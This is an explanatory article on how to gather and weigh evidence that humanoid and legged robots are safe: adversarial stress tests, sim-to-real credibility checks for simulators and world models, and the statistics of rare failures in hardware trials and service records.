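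They then attacked a much more robust controller, which had helped a team win an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The adversary could change the speed commands, add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own orientation, or push its feet with up to 15 newtons. No single type of disturbance caused a fall, so a test programme that varied one thing at a time would have passed this controller. Every combination of two types caused falls, as did all three together.

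None of this gives a failure rate. The adversary made the simple controller fall in 100% of runs because it was trained to. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. But the bound applies to each path separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. If the most likely path to a fall has a probability of one in a billion and 10,000 others are about as likely, the total is about 1 in 100,000. The bound also assumes that the search found the most likely path, which reinforcement learning cannot guarantee. A search that finds no failures is even weaker evidence, because a better search might find one.

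Searches are most useful for deciding what to fix and where to sample. Once engineers know that delays matter, they can give delays enough probability in Q. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which is useful to a developer who has just retrained a policy. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) found failures in a crude simulator and then adapted them to a detailed one to save computing time.

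### Scenario sampling on Rabbit, Cassie and Digit

In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) set out to map the conditions in which a legged robot stays upright. They tested six combinations of robot and controller in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using the two-legged robots Rabbit and Cassie and Agility's humanoid Digit. Their four test cases were sudden changes of speed, repeated switching between speeds, speed changes on slopes, and pushes from the front and side.

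Their algorithm starts with a large set of conditions on a grid. It picks a point at random and simulates up to ten seconds. If the robot falls, the algorithm removes that point and any others that led to the same failure, then tests nearby conditions. It stops after N clean runs in a row, where

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

If runs from the remaining set failed with probability ε or more, the chance of N runs without a failure would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. The formula sets N large enough to keep this chance below β. With ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001, N is 342. The campaigns with Digit took 619 runs on average, of which 116 failed or did not start properly.

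The resulting maps showed weaknesses that few engineers would have guessed. Rabbit could accelerate to 1.5 metres a second but easily fell when told to stop abruptly from that speed. One Cassie controller coped with slow and very fast switching between speeds but fell at the frequencies in between, so testing only the extremes would have missed the problem. Another resisted pushes from the left better at one walking speed and pushes from the right better at another, apparently because it drifted slightly to one side. One robot survived 100 trials with a 25-newton push from the left combined with a push along its walking direction, but fell in 5 of 10 trials when the sideways push came from the right, a weakness that tests from the left alone would have missed.

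However, "safe" here means that at most 2% of runs fail, with 99.9% confidence. To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence, the same formula requires about 690,000 runs in a row without a failure. Strictly, the 99.9% applies only to a set fixed in advance. The algorithm tries a new set after each failure, which gives an unsafe set more chances to pass, so the real confidence may be lower.

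### A rare-failure estimate from 2026

The closest recent equivalent is a July 2026 study by He and colleagues. Their main rare-failure test used a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, walking over bumps and hollows of up to 10 cm. A small network learned from earlier runs which terrain was risky, and the test drew that terrain more often. About 120,000 weighted runs gave a failure probability of 3.58 in 10,000. The researchers calculate that plain sampling would take about 2,800 runs per failure.

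They then trained a second policy on the risky terrain and let it take over when the predicted risk was high. The estimated failure rate fell to 1.47 in 10,000. In a matched comparison of the sampled runs, the change turned 681 failures into successes and 335 successes into failures. An update can thus make a robot safer overall and still introduce new ways to fail. The failures include runs in which the robot merely got stuck or was too slow, so these figures don't measure how often it failed dangerously.

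The same team tested vision-language-action models on two sets of simulated handling tasks. Failure rates fell from 1.87% to 1.40% on one set and from 14.4% to 13.3% on the other. Failures this common can be measured without importance sampling, and most presumably involve mishandling an object rather than endangering anyone. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), which presents a simulated stress test for such models, warns that better task success does not guarantee safety. None of these tests comes close to measuring a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 for a humanoid.

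### What the estimate depends on

Suppose the box-mover's engineers run their tests correctly and report a fall in 1 of 100,000 bumps. If another warehouse has wet floors 10% of the time instead of 2%, the fall rate there is five times as high. The engineers can calculate this by reweighting their old runs. They also assumed that shoves and wet floors are independent, but people who slip may grab the robot. If hard shoves on wet floors are five times more frequent than the engineers assumed, the risk rises by another factor of five.

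The fall rate depends just as much on how often the robot is bumped. At the original figure of one fall in 100,000 bumps, a robot bumped once every 100 hours would fall once in 10 million hours, but one bumped every hour would fall once in 100,000 hours. These frequencies have to be measured in real warehouses. For legged robots, Capito and colleagues found no testing standard that specifies a suitable distribution, so they had to assume one.

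Parameters that nobody varied are harder to correct for. Weng and colleagues treated floor friction as background uncertainty and did not map its effect. Testing only slippery floors could also miss problems, because too much grip can be unsafe too. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise when a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid could not stop safely. It recognised 89% of unsafe states under normal simulated friction, 87% when they extended the friction range downwards and 75% when they extended it upwards. They explain that a braking robot may tip over if its feet cannot slip at all.

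The result is also about a simulated robot. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, separate the distribution of real trials from the one that a simulator produces. More simulated runs bring an estimate closer to the simulator's average, which may differ from the real robot's average because of the sim-to-real gap. Similar success rates can also hide differences in how a robot moves. In the real stair-climbing tests reported in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), one policy completed 49 of 50 trips and another completed all 50, but the robot scuffed its feet twice as often under the first policy.

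How a policy was trained affects which simulator errors are most worrying. A policy trained in a simulator may have learned to rely on a quirk of the simulator's physics. A test in the same simulator would not expose this, so the simulated failure rate is likely to be too low. A policy trained on real-world recordings won't have learned such quirks, but it may fail in the test because rendered images look unlike the recordings, which is likely to make the simulated failure rate too high.

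Individual failures found in simulation are easier to check on a real robot than failure rates. Shi and colleagues replayed their attack on a real ANYmal, using only the speed commands and orientation errors. Both the simulated and the real robot lost their balance with errors of up to 3 degrees, and neither did with errors of up to 2 degrees. Engineers could test the box-mover's combination of shove, wet floor and delay in the same way, with a harness to catch the robot. Confirming the rate of 1 in 100,000 would take a very large number of real bumps.

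## When does a simulator match reality well enough to count as evidence?

The simulated box-mover falls once in 100,000 bumps. A warehouse owner can rely on that number only if the simulator models the relevant physics accurately, and no simulator is accurate in every respect. How accurate it has to be depends on what the manufacturer wants to conclude. For example, a simulator that can be used to reliably identify the better of two policies may still give badly wrong estimates of how often either fails.

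### Where simulators go wrong

Balance depends heavily on timing. In a simulator, sensor readings, commands and physics advance in step. On a real robot, networks and operating systems add small, varying delays. Cambridge Consultants' *How we’re taking physical AI from simulation to reality* (2026) warns that a delay of a few milliseconds can destabilise a balance controller. If the controller runs 1,000 times a second, a five-millisecond delay means that it acts on information five steps old. A leap that works in simulation may also trip a motor's current limit on the real robot. A real robot has to estimate its orientation from noisy sensors, while a simulator can supply the exact value.

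Handling objects depends more on images and on exactly where the hand goes. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, copied a real arm's stiffness and damping settings into a simulator. The simulated arm strayed from the real arm's path and missed a drinks can, but grasped it after they tuned the settings. Appearance also mattered to one policy, Octo-Base, which never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours but succeeded in 29% of attempts with one of the corrected versions. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the change than another policy.

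Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. World Labs notes that cables, packaging and tools deform in ways that simple models cannot fully capture. A half-empty carton may sag in the box-mover's hands, and a load that slides inside the carton shifts the robot's balance.

People are probably the hardest part to simulate. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a Google DeepMind team, lists humans among the things physics simulators struggle to reproduce accurately. A simulated person needs a body that yields under pressure and needs to react as a real person might, such as by stepping back, freezing or grabbing the robot's arm. If simulated workers always step aside, the robot will look safer than it is.

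| Source of error | Balance | Handling objects | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Whether a foot holds or slips | Whether a grip holds | How hard a blow or pinch is |
| Motors and delays | Whether a recovery step lands in time | Whether the hand reaches its target | How soon the robot stops |
| Sensors and images | Errors in estimated tilt | Failure to recognise an object | Failure to see a person |
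| Soft objects | Loads that shift | Bags, cables and cartons that deform | Body tissue that yields, clothing that catches |
| Human behaviour | Shoves and grabs | Minor, except when handing things over | Who is within reach, and whether they can get away |

### Ranking, average success and individual failures

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of real trials, and in 60%, 50% and 40% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the policies correctly but underestimates each success rate by 30 percentage points. Researchers usually report the Pearson correlation r between real and simulated results. Because r is 1 whenever the results, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, it is 1 here despite the error.

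Li and colleagues proposed a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. With Rᵢ as the real success rate of policy i and N policies in total, it is

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. If the simulator swapped the two best policies in the example, the worst violations would be 10, 10 and 0 points, and the MMRV would be 6.7 points, or 0.067. Confusing two policies of similar quality therefore costs little.

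Neither measure shows whether a simulator reproduces rare dangerous failures. If the real box-mover falls once in 100,000 bumps and the simulated one never falls, their success rates differ by only 0.001 percentage points, even though the simulator has missed every event that could hurt someone. A developer choosing between two versions of a policy needs a correct ranking, and a warehouse owner estimating productivity needs an accurate average. A safety claim needs a simulator in which the robot falls under the conditions that make the real robot fall.

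### SIMPLER and later ranking tests

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for policies trained on real recordings, to rank policies correctly rather than copy reality exactly. They used real photographs as backgrounds and matched the textures of the arm and objects to the originals. In their main comparison, six policy versions picked up a can, moved objects next to each other, and opened and closed drawers, both in simulation and on a real robot. Simulated and real success had an average correlation of 0.92. Many developers instead compare policies by their prediction error on recordings held out from training, which correlated with real success at only 0.31.

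SIMPLER also reproduced some weaknesses. New plain table colours lowered success by 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, while new patterned surfaces lowered it by 25% and 24%.

The choice of policies probably raised the correlation. Three of the six were the same model at different stages of training, including one that had barely been trained, and almost any sensible test would rank that one near the bottom. The small sample also makes the estimate imprecise. By the standard formula, a single correlation of 0.92 among six policies has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.99.

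*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) retested SIMPLER and two other simulators with five newer vision-language-action models. The researchers varied the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction and, except in SIMPLER, the objects. *POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, turns short videos of real rooms into simulations. A physics engine calculates the motion, and a neural reconstruction of the room supplies the camera images.

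| Simulator | Policies | Trials | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, original test | 6 | About 1,500 across all its experiments | 0.92 |
| SIMPLER, retest | 5 | 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real, shared by the three retested simulators | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 5 | As above | 0.73 |
| REALM | 5 | As above | 0.79 |
| POLARIS | 5 | Over 93,000 simulated and 600 real | 0.83 |

SIMPLER's correlation fell by more than half, and it was only 0.09 with reworded instructions. One possible reason is that many newer policies use a camera on the robot's moving wrist, which SIMPLER's flat photographic backgrounds cannot support. Whatever the cause, a simulator validated on one generation of policies needs to be checked again on the next.

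On the real arm, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes appeared to reduce performance the most, so an engineer relying on VLA-Arena would have worked on the wrong weakness. Libero, an older benchmark that Jain and colleagues tried for comparison, was even less informative. Nearly all their policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good.

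Before the simulated tests in POLARIS, Jain and colleagues trained every policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture that included simulated demonstrations, so that it could handle the simulator's images. They then compared the simulated results with those of the original policies on real robots. Without the extra training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. This is a sensible way to choose a model to develop further, but a safety assessor would be looking at simulated results for a different network from the one in the warehouse.

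### Average success and single outcomes

Errors in a simulator's physics can make its average success rate wrong even when it still ranks policies correctly. Jain and colleagues varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the arm's control settings by up to 10%. Every policy did worse, but the correlation with real results stayed at 0.76 or above. In SIMPLER's drawer tests, simulated and real success rates differed by about 14 percentage points on average, even with the best visual settings. A simulator with gaps that large cannot distinguish a policy that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 90%.

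In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated results case by case. They had a real arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and simulated the same policies with a 3D model of each object. For a policy trained on a single task, the real and simulated scores for each object correlated at 0.72. For a larger vision-language-action model, the correlation was 0.59 across four starting positions, but about −0.05 without the most difficult one. Apparently the simulator reproduced the difficulty of that position but did not predict which objects would cause trouble in the other three, where the policy did well.

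Even these figures slightly overstate how well the simulator matches reality. For each real starting position, Badithela and colleagues averaged the results from 20 simulated positions up to about a centimetre away, because predicting the outcome of one specific setup is extremely hard. The real robot did not always produce the same result when a trial was repeated, either.

This is a problem for safety testing because a policy that is ready for sale rarely fails, and its remaining failures have subtle causes. The correlation vanished under roughly these conditions. Individual failures in simulation can still occur on the real robot when the cause is simple and strong. For example, the orientation errors that toppled Shi and colleagues' simulated four-legged robot also made the real one lose its balance.

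### World models as test environments

A world model can replace the physics engine. Engineers give it a camera image of a real scene, the policy chooses a movement, and the model predicts the next camera images. The policy then responds to those images, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Engineers don't have to enter masses or friction coefficients, because the model has learned from video how things usually move.

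Google DeepMind researchers used Veo, the company's video generator, to predict how well robot policies would perform, after training it further on robot recordings. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot, with five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The whole study also included more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were consistently too low.

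The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, toys or coloured cloths, then recreated the scenes physically. For the best policy, the predicted and real success rates under these changes correlated at 0.86.

For safety, the most useful experiment was a search for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand was near it, and the gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. The search found these problems without risking injury, and without the detailed model of every item that a physics simulator would have needed. But these are selected examples, and the report gives no figure for how many predicted dangers failed to appear in reality, or how many real ones Veo missed.

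World models also generate physically impossible events. In one of the Veo episodes, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a more misleading error, in which the robot misses its grip but the generated video then shows a successful lift. *GroundedDream* (2026) attributes such errors to training mainly on successful demonstrations, which leaves world models biased toward predicting success even when a policy acts differently from those demonstrations. Two of the models tested in that paper overestimated success, most of all for the weakest policies.

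Newer models make fewer such errors. ProWorld predicts the robot's joint positions as well as the images, and its results correlated with real success at 0.95 over three policies and four tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. Across all 24, its model overestimated success by only 0.4 points, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. GroundedDream and DreamTrue both used a conventional simulator as the reference, so their figures do not include that simulator's own errors.

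Longer tasks are even harder to simulate, since each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven world models on eight tasks, using 324,000 short generated segments chained into episodes of 20 to 30. Small errors built up until they could change the evaluation result for a policy. Some common quality scores were misleading, because a still video scored well for background stability even though it showed none of the robot's actions.

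A generated video also contains no force measurements. A physics simulator can calculate that a hand pressed on someone with 80 newtons, while a person watching a generated clip can only see the contact. Ma and colleagues had an AI model rate the contact, force and friction in the videos, but its ratings had a slightly negative correlation with how well the world models predicted real outcomes.

All of these results, for both physics simulators and world models, come from robot arms handling objects, so none of them supports a claim about how often a humanoid falls.

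### A credibility assessment for the box-mover

A credibility assessment is a documented judgement of whether a simulator is accurate enough for a particular use. Regulators of automated vehicles already expect one. UN rules adopted in June 2026 require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria and manufacturers to combine simulation with track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposed amendment from the same month that would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the models and software around it). The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) set criteria for judging results from these toolchains. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, provides technical guidance on assessing the toolchains' credibility.

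These rules cover road vehicles, but the reasoning applies to robots too. ASME V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for simulations of medical devices, sets out a sequence that the box-mover's manufacturer could follow:

1. State the question. How often does the robot fall when someone bumps into it in this warehouse?
2. Define what the simulator contributes to the answer. Here it supplies the probability of a fall for each combination of shove, floor and sensor delay. Measurements in the warehouse supply how often each combination occurs.
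3. Judge the risk of relying on it. The risk grows with the simulator's influence on the decision and with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Both are high if simulation is the main evidence that a 66 kg robot won't fall on people, and low if engineers only use it to choose which policy to train further.
4. Set accuracy targets that suit the risk, before seeing any results. For example, the simulated and real robots must agree on whether they fall in at least 95 of 100 matching shoves.
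5. Verify the software, which means checking that it solves its own equations correctly. Engineers can halve the simulator's time step. If the fall rate changes noticeably, part of the result comes from the arithmetic.
6. Validate the simulator against real measurements that nobody used to tune it. Engineers should also vary friction and other uncertain values within their measurement error and see how far the answer moves.
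7. Compare the validation tests with the intended use. Shoves on dry concrete say little about a wet floor.
8. Decide whether the simulator is good enough, and record why. If it isn't, the manufacturer can improve it, restrict its use or rely more on hardware tests.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grades several aspects of credibility separately, including the quality of the input data and the robustness of the results. Separate grades make poor measurements easier to notice, even when the software is excellent.

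For the box-mover, the comparison in step 7 is likely to be the hardest. Its predicted falls happen when a hard shove, a wet floor and a sensor delay coincide, so the validation tests have to include that combination. Retraining can also undo the validation, because a new policy may move the robot in ways the earlier tests never covered.

### When training and testing share an error

A test in the training simulator cannot expose a policy's reliance on that simulator's flaws. For example, the simulator might let a foot pivot more easily than real rubber does on concrete. If the policy uses this pivot to recover from shoves, the pivot will work in every test in that simulator. Li and colleagues cite earlier robot navigation research in which policies trained in simulation may have exploited a simulator's flaws this way.

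Testing a policy in a second simulator can reveal whether it exploits flaws in the first. Cambridge Consultants trained humanoid policies in Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator, and checked them in MuJoCo, which the company considers more realistic about contact and stability. It calls this check one of its most reliable indicators before hardware tests.

A second simulator adds more evidence when its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose each of two simulators misses 10% of the ways in which the real robot can fall. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 1%. But engineers often load the same robot model into both, with the same masses and motor limits. If errors in that shared model account for six of the ten percentage points, and the remaining errors are independent, both miss about 6.2%.

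Some errors come from assumptions in the training setup rather than from the physics. Cambridge Consultants unknowingly trained its control code to assume that the robot always starts facing one direction. The robot fell over the first time the team started it facing the opposite way. Testing in a second physics engine would not have revealed this error if the simulated robot had started in the usual direction there too.

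If no recording shows a person stepping into the path of a moving arm, a policy trained on those recordings has not learned how to respond, and a world model trained on them has not learned to predict what happens next. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new situations or exploits the model's flaws. It therefore makes sense to test a policy with a tool whose errors have a different source from those in the policy's training. A physics simulator is a useful check on a policy trained on recordings, and a world model built from real video can be a useful check on a policy trained in a physics simulator.

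Hardware tests are the only check that does not depend on a model of reality. The simplest kind replays the same commands on the real and the simulated robot. Li and colleagues measured the difference between the two paths of the hand as

(1/T) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖

where xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the real and simulated positions at step i of T, and added a similar term for the hand's orientation. In the can-picking test, total errors of 0.13, 0.27 and 0.43 went with rank violations of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.10. The more closely the simulated arm followed the real one, the better the simulator ranked the policies.

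Replaying commands checks the physics but not how the policy reacts, so the box-moving robot also needs paired tests with the policy running. Engineers could put the robot in a slack harness, give it a measured shove and simulate the same shove. They should compare the timing of the recovery step, the force on the foot and the tilt of the body, as well as whether the robot falls. If the real foot lands 40 milliseconds later than the simulated one, the simulation has an error even though both robots stayed upright.

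Testing the real robot in conditions where the simulator predicts a fall reveals false alarms. To find falls that the simulator misses, engineers also have to shove the real robot in conditions where the simulated one stays upright, and there are far more of those. If an unknown weakness made the real robot fall once in 1,000 ordinary bumps, 100 times as often as the simulator predicts, engineers would still have about a three in four chance of seeing no falls in 300 real bumps.

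## What can real-world data prove, and how much of it is needed?

A test on a real robot has no sim-to-real gap, since the friction, delays and people are real, but it is slow. A simulator can simulate ten million bumps in a day, while 300 real ones, at ten minutes each, take 50 hours. Much of what developers call real-world data also doesn't come from testing the finished robot.

### Training data, test data, trials and service records

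| Data | What it records | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What people or earlier robots did | A list of situations the policy had a chance to learn from |
| Held-out test data | Similar recordings, kept out of training | How closely the policy predicts recorded actions |
| Controlled hardware trials | The finished robot in chosen conditions | Its average performance in those conditions |
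| Service records | The finished robot at customers' sites | How often it causes injuries or fails dangerously in use |

Developers tend to publicise training data the most. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced that the company would record human behaviour in buildings owned by the investment firm Brookfield, which has over 100,000 homes and 160 million square feet of logistics space. Recordings of people, even from all of these buildings, would not show how a robot behaves after learning from them.

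A policy trained on a varied dataset can still have weaknesses that are hard to guess. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick up objects, using more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects and positions. It succeeded in about 65% of trials in familiar conditions. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut this to about 10%. A person standing close to the table made almost no difference, although someone reading through the dataset would probably have worried more about that than about the table height.

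Held-out recordings are not much better as evidence. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) compared six policies and found that those that predicted held-out actions more accurately tended, if anything, to do worse on a real arm. Li and colleagues had found a weak tendency for more accurate policies to do better.

That leaves hardware trials and service records as evidence of how often a robot fails. The value of either doesn't depend on whether the policy learned in a simulator or from recordings. But a developer that trains a new policy on service records can't also use those records as an independent test of it. Data-driven developers have particular reason to train on them.

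### Measuring coverage of the operating conditions

An assessor also needs to know how much of the range of operating conditions the trials covered. The simplest measure is a grid. The box-mover's engineers might list ten conditions, such as floor type, lighting, box weight and distance to the nearest person, and divide each into four levels. That gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, too many to try on hardware. Engineers could instead aim to cover every combination of levels for any two conditions. There are only 720 of these, and each trial covers 45. But the box-mover falls when a hard shove, a wet floor and a sensor delay coincide, and a test plan built around pairs can miss that. Covering every combination for any three conditions would raise the number from 720 to 7,680.

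A grid gives a situation that arises every hour the same weight as one that arises once a year. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from the 1950s, instead uses a log of real operation to estimate how much is still missing. Engineers sort n logged situations into types and count the types that occurred exactly once, f₁. The probability that the next situation belongs to a type they have never seen is then roughly

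f₁/n

If 50 types of situation each occurred once in a log of 10,000 situations, the estimated chance that the next situation is of a new type is 0.5%. A robot that faces a new situation every minute would then meet an unfamiliar type about every three hours and twenty minutes. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers define the types, and it requires the log to be a fair sample. A data-driven developer could take such a sample from its raw recordings before filtering or rebalancing them.

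Both methods rely on people to decide which differences matter. Majumdar and colleagues used the policy's own internal representation instead. They took real images from the start of a task and had an image-editing model alter them, for instance by adding a person or changing the lighting. The policy's network turned each edited image into a list of numbers, and software measured how far this was from the nearest training images. They then flagged every image beyond a certain distance, having set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged matched the policy's known failure rate. The predicted success rate R under a changed condition f is

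R_f ≈ 1 − α_f

where α is the share of edited images flagged.

This is called predictive red teaming, after the military practice of having a team play the enemy. In more than 500 hardware trials under 12 changed conditions, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. That was accurate enough to guide data collection. About an hour of extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success raised the success rate there by a factor of two to seven.

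As Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge, the method detects only differences that a camera can see. An edited image cannot show that a box weighs 12 kg or that a sensor has started to lag, so the method would miss the kinds of change that topple a humanoid. It therefore suits the vision-language-action model much better than the whole-body controller. Its errors of 10 to 19 points are also far too large for assessing rare failures.

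### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a robot completes n trials without a dangerous failure. If its true probability of failing is p in every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

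p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. The 95% means that a robot with a failure probability above the bound would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time, not that the tested robot has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

Badithela and colleagues write that most robotics studies report only 20 to 40 real trials. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten.

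For a robot that works continuously, hours replace trials. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when

T ≈ 3/λ

Showing that the rate of dangerous failures is below one per million hours, the limit for performance level d, takes about 3 million hours of operation without such a failure. A thousand robots working eight hours every day would need about a year to reach that total. A single dangerous failure in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

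Even robots that meet the safety requirement often fail this test. A robot that fails once in 2 million hours is twice as safe as required, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million hours without a failure. One that fails once in 10 million hours has a 74% chance. Detecting an unsafe robot takes much less time. If the true rate is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 will on average have its first within two weeks. Service records can therefore refute a safety claim much faster than they can confirm one, and people work next to the robots while the evidence accumulates.

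Public service records for humanoids are still short. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Figure's most mature deployment was at a BMW plant, where its earlier robot, Figure 02, loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 running hours. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, we could only conclude from the rule of three that the dangerous failure rate was below about one per 420 hours. A failure-free record would have to be 2,400 times as long to support performance level d.

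### How updates, new conditions and shared causes weaken the count

Sacra reports that Figure sends its deployed robots new software every week. In a week, 1,000 robots working eight hours a day accumulate 56,000 hours. If each update could change any behaviour, only the hours on the current version would count, and a week without failures could not show a failure rate below about one per 19,000 hours. Collecting 3 million hours before the next update would take about 54,000 robots. After an update that only improves towel folding, the manufacturer can still use earlier hours as evidence about balance, but only if its safety case shows that folding and balance don't affect each other.

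Moving the robot to a new site has a similar effect. Suppose 1% of the 3 million hours took place on wet floors. Those 30,000 wet hours are compatible with one dangerous failure per 10,000 wet hours. In a fish-packing hall where the floor is wet 20% of the time, the same robot could therefore fail dangerously once every 50,000 hours, 20 times as often as the original record seemed to allow.

Trials are seldom fully independent either. All trials in one warehouse share its floor, lighting and staff, so the hundredth adds less than the first. If engineers run m trials at each site, and outcomes at the same site have a correlation of ρ, n trials are worth about

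n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the site alone decides whether the robot fails, ρ is 1, and 3,000 trials at ten sites count as ten. With 95% confidence, ten clean sites show only that no more than 26% of all sites are dangerous.

Using a clean record as evidence of safety also means assuming that someone would have noticed a failure. If a robot works in an aisle that nobody enters, its protective stop can fail without anyone noticing. For those operating hours to count as evidence that the stop works, the manufacturer has to test it regularly or log each occasion when the robot needed it.

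### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested how well Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, generalises across 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Figure reported 237 successes in 420 blind trials, or 56% (爱范儿, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026). A version that wasn't pretrained on Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour, had a success rate of only 9%.

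腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room task, with no partial credit. Any safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. Both versions had the same architecture and learned from the same task recordings, so the gap between 9% and 56% is good evidence that recordings of people help a humanoid cope with new surroundings.

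The homes, toys and bedding were new to the robot, but the chores were not. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) explains that Figure made three policies, one for each chore, from a common base model. The results suggest that the model generalises to some extent, at least for these three chores, although some in the industry say it doesn't really generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

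The 420 trials were not independent. There were 14 per home on average, and a cramped bedroom makes every attempt at the bed in that home harder. With a correlation of 0.2 within each home, the trials provide about as much information as 117 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 47% to 65%. If all 420 were independent, the interval would run from 52% to 61%.

Like any success rate, the 56% doesn't measure harm. It counts a safety intervention and a toy left under the sofa equally as failures. It could also count a run as a success if the robot made a bed perfectly but swung its elbow through the spot where a child usually stands.

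To judge safety, an assessor would want a separate log of falls, contacts, contact forces, distances to people and the reason for each intervention. If that log showed no dangerous events in 420 independent trials, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their rate at about one per 140 chores. For a robot that does three chores a day, that is about one every seven weeks.

### Automated and shared hardware tests

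Hardware trials are expensive mainly because a person has to watch the robot, score each attempt and put everything back. Zhou and colleagues automated all three jobs for a small robot arm at a table. They used about 1,000 images to adapt a vision-language model to judge whether, for example, a drawer was open. They trained a second policy on about 100 demonstrations to undo whatever the tested policy had done. Software kept the arm inside a fixed area, restarted failed motors and called a person if the restarts didn't help.

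AutoEval ran about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed help three times. Its results correlated at 0.94 with those of tests run by people. After about eight hours the motors overheated and the scores dropped, a problem that 30 trials would have missed. The team now pauses the tests for 20 minutes every six hours, which makes policies easier to compare. But a safety assessor would want to include trials with hot motors, because a robot on a ten-hour shift will have them too.

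AutoEval also repeats any trial in which a motor fails, often because the arm hit something hard, and leaves the failed attempt out of the results. Those collisions may be the most important events for safety, though leaving them out is reasonable when comparing skill. In a check of 50 trials, the system also scored three failures as successes, an error rate too high for measuring rare failures. Even at 850 trials a day, 3 million trials would take almost ten years on one station.

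*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) instead spread the testing across seven institutions, where evaluators compared seven policies on the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chose a scene and a task, ran two policies from the same starting position without knowing which they were, and judged which did better. The evaluators made 612 such comparisons and also ran the other five policies on every task, 4,284 runs in all, to establish a reference ranking. The ranking from the paired comparisons matched this reference better than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. For policies meant to work anywhere, a wide variety of scenes proved more useful than strict standardisation.

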